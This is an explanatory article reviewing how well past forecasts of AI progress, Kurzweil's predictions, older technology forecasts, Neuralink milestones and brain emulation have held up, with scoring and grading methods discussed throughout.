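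Her rulings may also change. She relied heavily on two AI models to assess the evidence, and they gave conflicting answers about the birthday party. One initially classified the short film as done, but the best examples, when she asked for them, were simpler scenes such as fish swimming. She notes that she picked tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI than much real work.

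She gave much lower probabilities to more extreme events in 2026. She gave a 10% chance that the leading company could dismiss all its technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its speed of progress. She gave a 5% chance to an AI that outperforms the best human expert in every field, and 0.5% to an unrecoverable loss of control over AI. If none of these events happens, her scores on them will barely differ from those of someone who gave each a 0% chance.

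AI Digest ran its survey again for 2026, with the AI Futures Project, and accepted entries until 25 January. The questions cover benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work. Because the forecasts are for the whole of 2026, it is too early to tell whether the accuracy on benchmarks in 2025 was due to skill or luck.

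## Named predictors and older technology forecasts

Predictions by well-known individuals get more attention than surveys or tournaments. Admirers of the inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil cite his expectation in the 1980s that a computer would beat the best human chess player in 1998, and one did so in 1997. Critics cite his 1999 prediction that phone calls in 2019 would routinely include three-dimensional images projected into the eye. Either example alone provides little evidence of how well he forecasts.

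### How predictions become famous

People choose famous examples after they know the results. Suppose 1,000 people each pick a random year from 2021 to 2040 for some breakthrough, and it happens in one of those years. About 50 of them will have named the right year, and any of the 50 could become known for foresight. People select failures too, and are more likely to keep quoting a famous scientist's confident mistake for decades than a cautious one.

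The blogger jessicata collects public predictions about AI each year and later evaluates them. Of eleven predictions about 2025, she judged eight to be wholly or mostly wrong because AI had achieved less than predicted. One of the eight was Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by then. In the same period, most forecasters in tournaments and surveys were underestimating AI's benchmark scores. A likely reason for the difference, which she points out, is that people who make notable predictions about the near future tend to expect something impressive. She calls her list a convenience sample, so its failure rate doesn't apply to AI forecasts in general.

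Only one of the eleven predictions came with a probability, a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics during 2025. Others were hard to judge even afterwards. In early 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. Jessicata judged this false "in the relevant sense", but a reader replied that Amodei might have meant a simple count of lines of code.

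Some predictors also have a commercial interest in being believed. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reports that Kurzweil co-founded Singularity University, which charged $15,000 for nine days of executive training on fast-growing technologies. His businesses depended on the credibility of his forecasts, which the magazine found hard to score. A commercial interest gives predictors a reason to word their forecasts vaguely and grade them generously, though it doesn't make the forecasts wrong.

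A sound study avoids most of these problems by fixing its sample before anyone judges the results, for example by taking every prediction in one book or every prediction an organisation published in a given year. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) instead examines five predictions and arguments that were already famous. That suits its purpose of demonstrating methods of analysis, but five famous cases can't give a success rate.

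### A database of dates for human-level AI

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the best-known attempt to collect a broad sample of AI predictions. Two researchers searched the literature since 1950 and found 257 predictions, of which 95 gave a date for something like human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong then reduced each of the 95 to a single year. If a predictor gave a range, he used the midpoint, and if a predictor gave a year with a 50% probability, he used that year. For surveys, he used the median expert's answer.

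Armstrong and Sotala rejected the popular joke that predictors expect AI just in time to save them from dying. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy, only 12 gave a date within five years of the predictor's expected death. They also tested the joke that AI is always about twenty years away. Of 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%). They concluded that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, and like 15 predictions that had already failed.

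The comparison with non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column for expertise. The authors had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction rested on "expert authority", as opposed to a model or some other argument. Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks were therefore in both groups, because they had given reasons on some occasions and not on others. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made an error, and Armstrong regrouped the predictions by the predictor's occupation:

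| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

These percentages are based on very small numbers, but the groups no longer look alike. Researchers trying to build general intelligence make forecasts similar to those of futurists, and other AI researchers are more cautious. People who expect AGI soon may be more likely to work on it, so the difference doesn't show which group knows more.

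The resemblance to failed predictions is also weak evidence. Human-level AI had not arrived by 2012, so every prediction that it would arrive by then had failed, whether its reasoning was good or bad. Repeatedly predicting AI in "twenty years" is not necessarily an error either. Someone who thinks AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year, if it hasn't arrived already, will always see a 50% chance of it arriving within about 20 years.

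The database may also over-represent optimists. The well-known early predictions came from people who chose to publish a date, and under Armstrong's rule a whole survey counts as only one prediction. Donald Michie's survey of computer scientists, published in 1973, covered about ten times as many people as had made well-known public predictions before 1980. Most of his respondents correctly thought human-level AI would not arrive by 2014.

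The most reliable finding is that the predictors disagreed. Expert predictions often differed by fifty years, so most of the experts must be wrong by decades, whenever AI arrives.

### Grading Kurzweil

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* is a better sample because it contains long lists of statements about 2009 and 2019. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Armstrong divided the 2009 predictions into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers to grade them on a five-point scale from true to false. Other volunteers, on the website Youtopia, graded the same predictions. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019 and 34 volunteers, who made 3,078 assessments. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the breakdown for 2019.

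| Year predicted | Assessors | True or weakly true | Cannot decide | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Nine volunteers | 42% | about 12% | 46% |
| 2009 | Youtopia volunteers | 30% | about 13% | 57% |
| 2019 | 34 volunteers | 24% | 10% | 67% |

Kurzweil's own count for 2009 was far higher. One version had 102 of 108 predictions correct (94%) and another had 127 of 147 (86%). Part of the gap may come from how he divided the text into predictions. If three predictions depend on a fourth that fails, a generous grader can count one miss, while someone grading sentence by sentence counts four.

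Splitting a prediction into separate statements can also raise the predictor's score. Kurzweil wrote that by 2009 intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong's list counted this as two statements, and one assessor marked the first false and the second true. The passage was wrong about intelligent roads, its only surprising claim. A reader who required every part of a prediction to be basically right judged 10–20% of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 correct.

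The 2019 statements also varied greatly in difficulty. The volunteers rated "the human underclass continues as an issue" the most accurate. They agreed unanimously on only five statements. They rated all five false, and each concerned lifelike virtual presence or touch. These errors seem to come from one mistaken belief about virtual reality, which Kurzweil had applied to phone calls, medicine and sex.

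Armstrong thought that even 30% was well above chance. When a reader asked what chance would be, he replied that this was his subjective impression and that there was "no decent way of establishing a base rate". Without a base rate, it is hard to tell a good forecaster from someone who mixes bold statements with safe ones. A fairer test would have asked other people in 1999 which of Kurzweil's statements they expected to come true. One reader remembered marking up a copy of the book this way as a teenager, but that copy would record only one person's expectations.

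The lower score for 2019 suggests that Kurzweil's predictions were less accurate at twenty years than at ten, though part of the drop could have other causes, because the statements and most of the assessors were different. The verdicts also depend on when the predictions are graded. Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 most meetings and most contact between teachers and students would be remote. Both predictions were false that year and seemed to come true in 2020, because of a pandemic he hadn't predicted. The technology had been available for years, but most people hadn't wanted to use it that way.

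### The Olympiad wager

Christiano and Yudkowsky avoided many of these problems by publishing the terms of their bet on whether an AI would win gold at any of the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky won, but he had only put the chance above 16%, while Christiano had put it below 8%. If we treat those figures as exact forecasts, Yudkowsky's Brier score is 0.71 and Christiano's is 0.85. Both would have scored much better with a forecast of 50%.

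Before the 2025 contest, Christiano explained how he would settle the bet in a comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The system had to finish each day's problems within 4.5 hours, with no partial credit. A company couldn't make a hundred attempts and report the best one, or adjust its system after seeing the problems. He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible. This last rule could have mattered, because OpenAI did not enter the contest and graded its own result, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). It became less important because Google DeepMind (2025) reported that the Olympiad's coordinators had officially graded its Gemini model, which solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42.

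Christiano made a second forecast in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, giving only a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at any of the four Olympiads. In 2025 neither company's model solved the hardest problem, which was the sixth. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* calls that problem "brutal", says only two others since 2000 were as hard, and rates the other five as easy to medium. Epoch AI argues that earlier systems could already solve problems at that level, so the gold mainly showed better reliability rather than new ability. Christiano had said in 2022 that a gold without the hardest problems would change his mind in the same direction as solving them, but by less.

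He also explained his error. In 2021 he first thought gold by 2025 was completely out of reach, but he raised his probability the same week after looking at past problems and medal thresholds. He had competed at the Olympiad and thought people tend to overestimate the difficulty of tasks in their own field. Yudkowsky had also picked the question on which he most disagreed with Christiano, so it was more likely to be one of Christiano's weaker forecasts. Christiano wrote that progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected. That could mean he was unlucky or that his range was too low, and one bet isn't enough to tell which.

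### Hinton on radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer who later won a Nobel prize, made a prediction with no probability and no agreed test. MRI Questions' *Is the Singularity Near* quotes him as saying that people "should stop training radiologists now" because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. He then added, "It might be ten years". According to Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, two other leading AI researchers were on stage and neither objected.

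Hinton's remark combines a prediction about how well AI would read scans with advice about careers, but most later commentary has treated it as a prediction about jobs. His advice implied that hospitals would need fewer new radiologists, but he didn't say the job would be obsolete by 2024, which is how a trainee radiologist recalled the prediction in The New Republic.

The employment evidence so far is against Hinton's prediction. Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* reports that the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota had 400 radiologists in 2025, 55% more than in 2016. American radiologists earned an average of $571,000 that year, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, cites a shortage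 of 600 imaging technicians in the San Francisco Bay Area, but this is less relevant because technicians operate the scanners and Hinton was talking about the doctors who interpret the images.

None of these figures measures how well AI reads scans compared with radiologists. The number of radiologists could grow even if AI outperformed them, if cheaper or better scans led doctors to order more. A Spanish hospital's head of radiology describes something similar in Xataka's *La IA no ha acabado con los radiólogos*, saying that AI has improved image quality and that demand for scans and radiologists' reports has risen. European law also requires a human to supervise AI used in diagnosis, however accurate it is.

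The evidence on performance is more mixed. Another radiologist told Xataka that on emergency images of the chest and of bones and muscles, AI is about as good as a general radiologist or an emergency doctor, but worse than a specialist. He added that it can mistake a nipple for a possible tumour, which creates extra work. This is one doctor's opinion about two kinds of image, but if it is roughly right, Hinton's five-year date was wrong, and so was his ten-year date for radiology as a whole, though AI came close on some routine tasks.

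Hinton now says he spoke too broadly and meant only the analysis of images, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. That narrower reading is possible, because his original statement compared deep learning with "radiologists" without mentioning the rest of their work. He also thinks he was wrong about the timing but not the direction, though a prediction about direction with no date can never be proved wrong.

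### A report that grades itself

The *State of AI Report* has published predictions for the following year since 2018 and grades the previous year's list in each new edition. Brooks also grades his predictions every year, using a list he fixed on 1 January 2018 that covers self-driving cars, AI and space travel, with dates up to 2050. *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01* (Brooks, 2019) was his first annual review. Both publish their predictions before the results, so nobody can quietly drop the failures. But in both cases, as with *AI 2027*, the predictor also chooses the questions and judges the results.

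State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists all 69 predictions graded so far: 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The success rate is 48%, or 57% if a partial hit counts as half. The latest ten did worse, with 2 hits, 5 partial hits and 3 misses. Ten predictions are too few to show a decline, but the number of partial hits shows how often the wording was open to dispute. For example, the report had predicted that a film made with AI would win major audience praise and spark a backlash. A short film won a public vote and a cinema chain then declined to show it, but the graders weren't convinced the praise was broad enough.

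The report gives a reason for each verdict, so readers can disagree with it. At least three of the hits look generous:

- In 2021 it predicted that a small image model would match the best one with a tenth of the parameters. The model it credits had about a fifth, and only "almost matched" the accuracy.
- In 2023 it predicted an AI-generated song in the top ten of the main American chart or on a Spotify list of the year's hits. Its evidence was a song that had already come out and another that reached number 27 in Germany.
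- It also predicted that a large AI company would acquire a maker of chips for running AI models. The next edition broadened "acquires" to "acquires or builds" and counted a hit.

If all three were misses, the strict success rate would fall from 48% to 43%. Because that change is small and the graders were strict elsewhere, the published rate is probably close to correct.

It is harder to say whether 48% is good, because the predictions have no probabilities and we can't tell whether the writers expected to be right half the time or nearly always. Some predictions were also fairly safe, such as the forecasts that Nvidia's rivals would not meaningfully weaken its position and that governments would make limited progress on global rules for AI. Others were unlikely, such as the prediction that a real-time AI-generated game would be the most-watched title on the streaming site Twitch. One of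 the nine open predictions for 2027 consists only of the words "AGI 2027", with no definition of AGI.

### Older technology forecasts

Forecasts from before the current AI boom cover longer periods, and researchers have checked several large sets of them. In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published a list of 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. The list makes a good sample because it was published in full 33 years before the deadline. Richard Albright's 2002 study, *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, counted a forecast as successful only if it was both good and timely. Fewer than half of the forecasts met both criteria, but about 80% of those on computers and communications did.

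If "very likely" meant a chance of at least 80%, Kahn and Wiener were well calibrated on computing and badly overconfident about everything else. Albright attributes the better accuracy in computing to long, steady trends in the capability and cost of the underlying technology. Armstrong and Sotala make the related argument that people predict progress much better when it needs only sustained work than when it needs a new insight. For several decades, making chips faster mostly required sustained work.

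In 2018, Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti judged forecasts of military technology more favourably. Expert assessors used published sources to check 1990s forecasts of what armies would have by about 2020. The forecasts were quite accurate on several measures, even 20 to 30 years ahead. Forecasts about gathering and processing information were significantly more accurate than those about technologies with physical effects, such as weapons. The assessors saw no secret material, so they could have missed some successes, though they didn't consider this a serious problem. Armies order much of their equipment decades ahead, so some of these forecasts may have served partly as plans.

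Carie Mullins and colleagues collected a wider sample of forecasts, covering many technologies, from industry, government and academic documents. In a 2013 paper, Mullins, Shannon Fye and others tested nine features of a forecast and found that only two, its method and how far ahead it looked, clearly affected accuracy. Shorter-range forecasts did better, and quantitative methods did better than qualitative ones. Forecasts based on expert opinion had the largest share of events that eventually happened, but quantitative methods were better at predicting when. The forecasts were about as likely to be too early as too late, so the sample gives no support for adjusting every date in one direction.

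Vague wording was a problem here too. Mullins and her colleagues recorded how much interpretation each forecast needed before they could check it, and forecasts in government documents needed the most. Those forecasts had a similar success rate to the others, which suggests that the interpretation didn't systematically raise or lower it.

Science-fiction writers are harder to assess because people tend to remember their correct predictions. In 2022 the consultancy Arb Research tried to avoid this bias by searching the non-fiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein for predictions, most of which were Clarke's. Among the unambiguous predictions that looked at least ten years ahead, Asimov and Clarke were right a little under half the time and Heinlein about a quarter of the time. Excluding ambiguous predictions can raise or lower a writer's score, depending on how many were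 near misses. Heinlein reviewed his own 1950 predictions in print in 1965 and 1980.

These success rates shouldn't be ranked against one another, because each study set its own standard and none could measure how surprising the predictions were. Comparisons within a study are more reliable, since the same people judged all the forecasts by the same rules. The evidence that shorter-range forecasts are more accurate comes mainly from Mullins and colleagues, with some support from Kurzweil's two sets of grades. The evidence that computing forecasts are more accurate is more consistent. Albright found this, as did Kott and Perconti, and the forecasts that Mullins and colleagues collected on computers and robotics were also more accurate than the rest. But all three studies cover the decades in which chips improved steadily, so their results may all reflect that same success.

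## Forecasts of brain implants and brain emulation

The older studies suggest that computing is easier to forecast than physical technology, and brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) involve both. Software interprets the signals, but a surgeon first has to implant the electrodes, and a regulator has to permit it.

Forecasts in this field mostly concern five milestones. Four involve implants: the first human implant, which is a single operation on a known day; the number of people who have received the device; regulatory approval to sell it; and how fast a person can move a cursor, type or speak through it. The fifth and most ambitious is a simulation of a whole nervous system, whether a worm's or a person's, which needs a great deal of biological data but no patients.

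Nobody seems to have scored a large set of neurotechnology forecasts, as Levermore and Metaculus did for AI. The questions in 2011 and 2017 surveys of BCI researchers were too vague for the answers to be checked. Informal forecasts exist, but people can grade them generously. Before Neuralink, founded by Elon Musk in 2016, held its first public presentation in July 2019, one forum user gave a 30% chance that every product discussed would be invasive. When this came true, the user counted the prediction as correct, although they had thought it unlikely. This leaves only a handful of cases, most of them about Neuralink, which aren't enough to calculate an accuracy rate.

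### The first Neuralink implant

Noland Arbaugh, who had been paralysed from the neck down since 2016, became the first person with a Neuralink implant on 28 January 2024. According to Vance in *The Merge*, a surgeon in Phoenix removed a circular piece of Arbaugh's skull, and the company's robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement.

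Metaculus users had been forecasting this date for two years, in *When will Neuralink first implant a brain-machine interface device in a living human?* (Jgalt, 2022). The page, with 110 forecasters, shows a community forecast of 22 August 2024, almost seven months too late. This is probably the last forecast before the question resolved, since that is what Metaculus normally displays. If so, the error is weak evidence of poor forecasting, because people can only give future dates until an event happens, which makes the last median nearly always late. Someone who knew in January 2024 that Neuralink was recruiting patients, but not when it would operate, could reasonably have given a date several months away.

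If the August date was instead predicted when the question opened in January 2022, it was a good forecast. It implied a wait of 31 months, and the actual wait was 24.

Xela (2021), a forum user, gave a 70% chance that Neuralink would have a basically working device in a human within a year. Xela expected that if this failed, the main reason would be a lack of legal permission or concern about long-term safety. Neuralink took 32 months. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, allowed a human trial after 24 months, in May 2023, and Neuralink implanted the device eight months later.

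Xela reviewed the forecast in 2026 and called the 70% obviously too high. Its Brier penalty is 0.49, about twice the penalty for saying 50%. Xela had correctly identified approval as the obstacle, and the eight months between approval and surgery would have fit easily inside the predicted year. The mistake was to overestimate the chance of approval, which had to be at least 70% to be consistent with the forecast. Xela also acknowledged underestimating the age of the basic technology. A patient had moved a computer cursor with an implanted electrode in the late 1990s, so Neuralink was unusual for trying to turn the technique into a product.

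### Musk's own dates

Musk has given dates for Neuralink milestones since 2017, when he told the blog *Wait But Why* that the company aimed to bring a product for severe brain injuries to market in about four years. The next table compares that date and six later ones with what happened.

| Musk's statement | Milestone | His date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2017 | Product for severe brain injuries on sale | About 2021 | No approved device by December 2026 |
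| July 2019 | First human trial | 2020 | First implant in January 2024 |
| December 2021 | First human implants | 2022 | January 2024 |
| Late 2022 | First human implant | About May 2023 | January 2024 |
| July 2024 | 1,000 patients | By 2026 | 26 by June 2026 |
| March 2025 | First implant to restore sight | End of 2025 | None by 3 December 2026 |
| December 2025 | High-volume production | 2026 | Not evident by early December 2026 |

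All seven dates were too early or look likely to be. The wait for the first human implant was between two and three times as long as Musk had forecast, even if we give him until the last day of each year he named. His errors became smaller as the operation approached (about three years, then 13 months, then eight months), but largely because he was forecasting over shorter periods.

Fortune quotes Musk as saying in December 2021 that the company hoped to have the device in its first humans "next year, pending FDA approval". Because he used "hope" and "pending", he could say that he had made no firm prediction about 2022. In late 2022 he was more definite about the device, calling it ready for humans in a post that Fortune (2022) reproduced, but he added that the timing depended on the FDA's approval process. The FDA gave permission almost exactly six months later. He would have been right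 if he had been forecasting permission for a trial, but he had underestimated the steps between permission and surgery.

By then the human trial was already late. Fortune (2022) noted that Musk had first aimed for 2020 and had postponed the trial several times. The four dates for the first implant and the first product were the company's main public targets for its first seven years, so they aren't just a few chosen failures, even though Musk's fame makes the delays easy to remember.

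The forecast of 1,000 patients missed by much more. Clubic's *Elon Musk promet de rendre la vue aux aveugles*, a French technology report, dates it to July 2024, when Neuralink was in its first year of human operations. The company had 12 implanted patients in September 2025 and 21 participants at the end of January 2026. Basenor's *Neuralink Shows Trial Participants Driving Wheelchairs With Their Minds*, an article on a retailer's blog, reports 26 by 22 June. These figures suggest about two new patients a month in late 2025 and one a month in early 2026. At two a month, reaching 1,000 would take another 40 years. No early safety trial enrols patients on that scale, so Musk's forecast depended on Neuralink completing such trials and getting approval to sell its implant within about two years.

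The sight-restoring device, Blindsight, sends images from a camera to electrodes in the visual cortex, bypassing the eye. According to Clubic, Musk told a meeting in Wisconsin in March 2025 that the first human would receive it that year. *Elon Musk Says First Neuralink Blindsight Implant Is Coming Soon* (zhangguanghua, 2026) reports that nobody had received it by 3 December 2026, when Musk again said the operation was close. The article predicts that the operation will most likely happen before the end of the year, but notes that Neuralink had no registered trial for restoring vision and still needed permission.

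On 31 December 2025, Musk promised "high-volume production" and an almost entirely automated operation during 2026, as Fierce Biotech's *Neuralink to kick-start 'high-volume production' of brain-computer interface devices* reports. He didn't say how many devices would count as high volume. On 2 December 2026, the company's president advertised for a head of manufacturing and said the waiting list had more than 10,000 people. The advertisement and the small number of patients suggest that large-scale production hadn't begun, although the company may simply have been replacing its manufacturing chief.

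Musk knew far more about the device than Metaculus users did, and he knew what his company had sent to the FDA. His forecasts were still worse than theirs on the one milestone where we can compare them, even if the community's August 2024 date was its first forecast rather than its last. In late January 2022 he was aiming for 2022, which was at least 13 months too early. His dates were consistently too early, but they may have been partly targets rather than what he privately expected.

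### Other implant questions

The few other resolved platform questions are less informative about the technology. In June 2021, Metaculus' *Will Bill Gates fund a brain-computer interface company before 2031?* (2021) asked about an investment decision. The community prediction was 20%, and the question resolved yes. The community's Metaculus baseline score was −27.7, where higher is better and a constant forecast of 50% gets zero. The early-resolution bias described earlier applies, because the question could not resolve no before 2031.

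A question whose deadline has passed avoids that bias. Manifold's *Will a major tech company* asked whether any of four large technology companies would announce that it was buying a neurotechnology start-up during 2025. It resolved no in January 2026. But the question mostly tested knowledge of company strategy, since a company can buy a start-up whether or not the technology works.

Metaculus' *Will any coding tool introduce an integration with brain-computer interface technology before November 2026?* had 258 forecasters and a community prediction of 2% in June 2026. People with Neuralink implants could already write code by moving a cursor, but this required no special coding tool. Three days before the deadline, Neuralink described a closer case, in which a patient who had lost his speech could think "Hey Neuralink" followed by a task, and the AI system Grok would carry it out on his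 computer, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink : privé de parole, il téléphone de nouveau à sa femme*. This was a prototype that the implant's maker built at the patient's home, so it doesn't appear to meet the condition. If Metaculus rules no, the 2% forecast will have a Brier penalty of only 0.0004, but almost anyone would have scored well on such an unlikely event.

Musk's promises have also prompted forecasting questions. Manifold's *Will an implantable device to treat tinnitus be available anywhere in the world before 2027?* followed a promise he made in April 2023. Its conditions are easy to meet, since any company's device counts, in any country, with no minimum benefit to patients. But traders gave it only a 15% chance in September 2025.

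Longer-range questions attract few forecasters, and their forecasts can change a lot. On Metaculus, the community prediction that humans will be able to communicate by telepathy before 2050 fell from 60% to 43% by June 2026. Fewer than 40 people had made forecasts on the question.

Forecasts of sales approval have been steadier. In December 2024, Metaculus' *When will the US FDA grant Neuralink permission to sell and implant* (2020) had a median of January 2034, a 50% range from June 2029 to August 2047, and a 23% chance of a date beyond 2049. The median moved to October 2034 by September 2025 and back to August 2033 by June 2026. Neuralink went from three patients to 26 in those 18 months. The small change in the forecast could still be reasonable, because having more patients doesn't settle whether the FDA will find the device safe and useful enough to sell.

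Some forecasters may also be predicting different events. The question's full title refers to implants for "general consumers", while a shorter title on the same site mentions only FDA approval for Neuralink's devices. Approval for people with severe paralysis could come years before approval for everyone else. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's question avoids this ambiguity by specifying approval for able-bodied people by the end of 2030.

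### Why implants take longer than benchmark scores

A company with a new AI model can run a benchmark the same day and publish the score. Minerva, for example, raised the best MATH score by more than 40 points in a single announcement. Neuralink, by contrast, had to complete several steps one after another before its first operation, and it controlled only some of them.

Manifold's *Will Neuralink's PRIME study report any unanticipated adverse device reactions?* gives much of the trial's timeline. Neuralink opened a register of possible patients in December 2022. In May 2023 it received an investigational device exemption, which allows a company to test an unapproved device on people. An independent ethics board approved the study in September, when recruitment began, and the operation followed in January 2024. The study is meant to last six years.

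A chain like this makes overly optimistic dates likely even if the estimate for each step is sensible. Suppose a project has five independent steps, each with an 80% chance of finishing on time, and no step can make up for an earlier delay. The chance that all five finish on time is 0.8⁵, or 33%. A manager who adds up the likely length of each step will usually announce a date that is too early. AI projects also have steps, but many of them happen inside one company, which can repeat a failed step without anyone else's permission.

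Regulators can also disagree with a company about whether a step is finished. The FDA rejected Neuralink's first application in 2022 over major safety concerns about the device's lithium battery, the chance that its tiny wires would move to other parts of the brain, and whether a surgeon could remove it without damaging tissue. Musk called the device ready that December, but the FDA had to decide whether it was. Outsiders usually can't see the application or the objections, so they are in much the same position as people forecasting an AI company's unreleased model.

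The regulator's capacity can also change. The Drey Dossier, a newsletter critical of Neuralink, says that the government dismissed about 20 people from the responsible FDA office in February 2025, including scientists who were evaluating the company's implants. A forecaster could argue that the dismissals would delay reviews or make them less strict, and the trend in past patient numbers would not help decide between the two.

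Recruitment is slow because every participant needs an operation that carries risks of infection and bleeding, followed by years of observation. If a fault affects one patient, it can be wrong to operate on the next until the company understands it. The waiting list has more than 10,000 people, which suggests that lack of interest isn't the limit, though many of them may not qualify.

Some faults also appear only in people. In the weeks after Arbaugh's operation, several of the threads pulled back from his brain, and the number of working electrodes fell. Engineers restored his control of the cursor by changing the software that interpreted the remaining signals. Changing the hardware took longer because it required new implants in new patients. Neuralink reports that after its fixes the signal improved in 18 of the next 20 participants. This is encouraging, but it will take years of use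 to show whether the improvement lasts.

Decoding speed is the implant milestone most like an AI benchmark, since better software can raise it without another operation. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink : 21 participants, des essais dans 4 pays, une voix rendue* summarises Neuralink's figures. By January 2026, several participants had reached the 8 to 10 bits a second that an able-bodied person typically transmits with a mouse, and one passed 10 bits a second in his first week. Others typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining movements of their ten fingers.

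The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours* reports that Neuralink had recorded more than 50,000 hours of brain activity by October 2026 and claimed a new performance record. The company also moved a decoding model from one participant to another, leaving 99% of the model unchanged, and the transferred model outperformed the second participant's existing system. If this works generally, each new patient could start with a better decoder.

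Forecasters might predict decoding speed well by extending the trend, but no question about it on a forecasting platform seems to have resolved. The trend may also be less regular than in computing. Brain signals vary with a person's tiredness and attention, and a decoder can lose accuracy as the signals drift, a risk that *Superintelligence, Superintimate* lists alongside surgical harm. The best result from some twenty people may also depend heavily on who happened to join. All of these figures come from the company. According to The Drey Dossier, the company promised in October 2025 to publish a peer-reviewed paper on the human trials, but the paper had not appeared by December 2026.

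### From demonstration to approved product

Another American company, Paradromics, put its device into a patient during epilepsy surgery, recorded signals and removed it intact in less than 20 minutes, according to Neurotech Reports. Its chief executive said the company had reached the clinical stage. A question about the "first human implant" could resolve yes on that operation. A forecaster who had a working long-term implant in mind would then be scored as correct, even though the event they meant to predict hadn't happened.

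Approval has often come long after demonstration. Doctors first tried using implanted electrodes to restore hearing in 1957, and the FDA approved cochlear implants for adults in 1984. Surgeons began placing long-term stimulators deep in patients' brains in the late 1960s, but the FDA first approved the treatment in 1997, for tremor. Part of that delay came from US rules introduced in 1976 that required evidence from trials, and from the lack of an agreed way to measure whether patients had improved.

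Funding can run out after a successful demonstration. A paralysed man controlled an artificial hand through the BrainGate implant in 2004, but Cyberkinetics, the company behind it, became unable to raise funds in 2009. University researchers continued the trials.

Approval can come faster than in these examples. Surgeons performed the first LASIK eye surgery in the United States in 1992, and the FDA approved devices for it six years later, but LASIK was much less invasive than brain surgery and had a huge market. The Metaculus median of August 2033 would put Neuralink's approval about nine and a half years after its first implant, slower than LASIK but much faster than cochlear implants. Such comparisons leave out devices that never won approval, so they make the typical wait look shorter than it is.

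Neuralink had no approved device anywhere by 30 October 2026, although it was running trials in the United States, Canada, Britain and the United Arab Emirates. NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*, a statement from one of the British hospitals involved, confirms seven participants there. Blindsight has an FDA "Breakthrough Device" designation, which speeds up communication and review but doesn't permit a human trial or sales.

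The company did move closer to the market at the end of the year. Zou, Sehgal and Sundar explain in *Neuralink* that new devices usually go through small feasibility studies before the pivotal trial that supports an application for approval. The FDA has now allowed Neuralink to begin a trial intended to lead to a commercial product, and *Neuralink ALS Trial Opens to Test Brain Implant Control* (John-Anyaehie, 2026) reports that enrolment was open on 1 December. The trial will test whether the implant helps people with severe paralysis to use computers. A product is therefore already five years later than Musk forecast in 2017, and the pivotal trial is only starting.

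Other companies may reach paying customers first. In 2025 the FDA cleared a thin sheet of electrodes from Precision Neuroscience, which surgeons can leave on the surface of the brain for up to 30 days. The device is a brain-computer interface (BCI), but not one that a paralysed person could use at home for years. If a forecasting question specified only that the FDA "approve a BCI", forecasters would disagree about whether that had already happened.

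### Simulating a brain

Brain emulation means copying a particular nervous system in software closely enough that the copy behaves like the original. The best-known forecasts that gave dates for it were less accurate than those for brain implants, even though emulation needs no patients and computing power has grown enormously.

At a conference in July 2009, the neuroscientist Henry Markram said that a detailed, working model of the human brain was possible within ten years. He led the Blue Brain Project in Lausanne and later helped found the Human Brain Project, which the European Union funded with about €600 million from 2013 to 2023. By the end of 2019, no one had come close to simulating a human brain. In 2015 Markram and a large team published a detailed simulation of about 31,000 neurons in a rat's cortex, but a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, nearly three million times as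 many.

The Human Brain Project is an imperfect test of whether Markram's goal was achievable, because its organisers changed its leadership and priorities after hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter against its plans in 2014. It ended with brain atlases and shared computing tools, which were useful to other researchers but weren't what he had forecast. Still, the reorganisation can't explain why the forecast missed by so much. Many critics had objected that nobody knew enough about the brain to build such a simulation, and a larger computer wouldn't have supplied the missing knowledge.

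The roundworm *C. elegans* has also proved difficult to emulate, although it has only 302 neurons and biologists published a map of their connections in 1986. In 2011 David Dalrymple, who was starting a project to emulate the worm, wrote that he would be extremely surprised if the problem were still open in 2020. He gave no percentage, but "extremely surprised" suggests he put the chance of failure at perhaps 5% or less. The problem was still open in 2020, so a 95% forecast of success would have a Brier penalty of 0.90.

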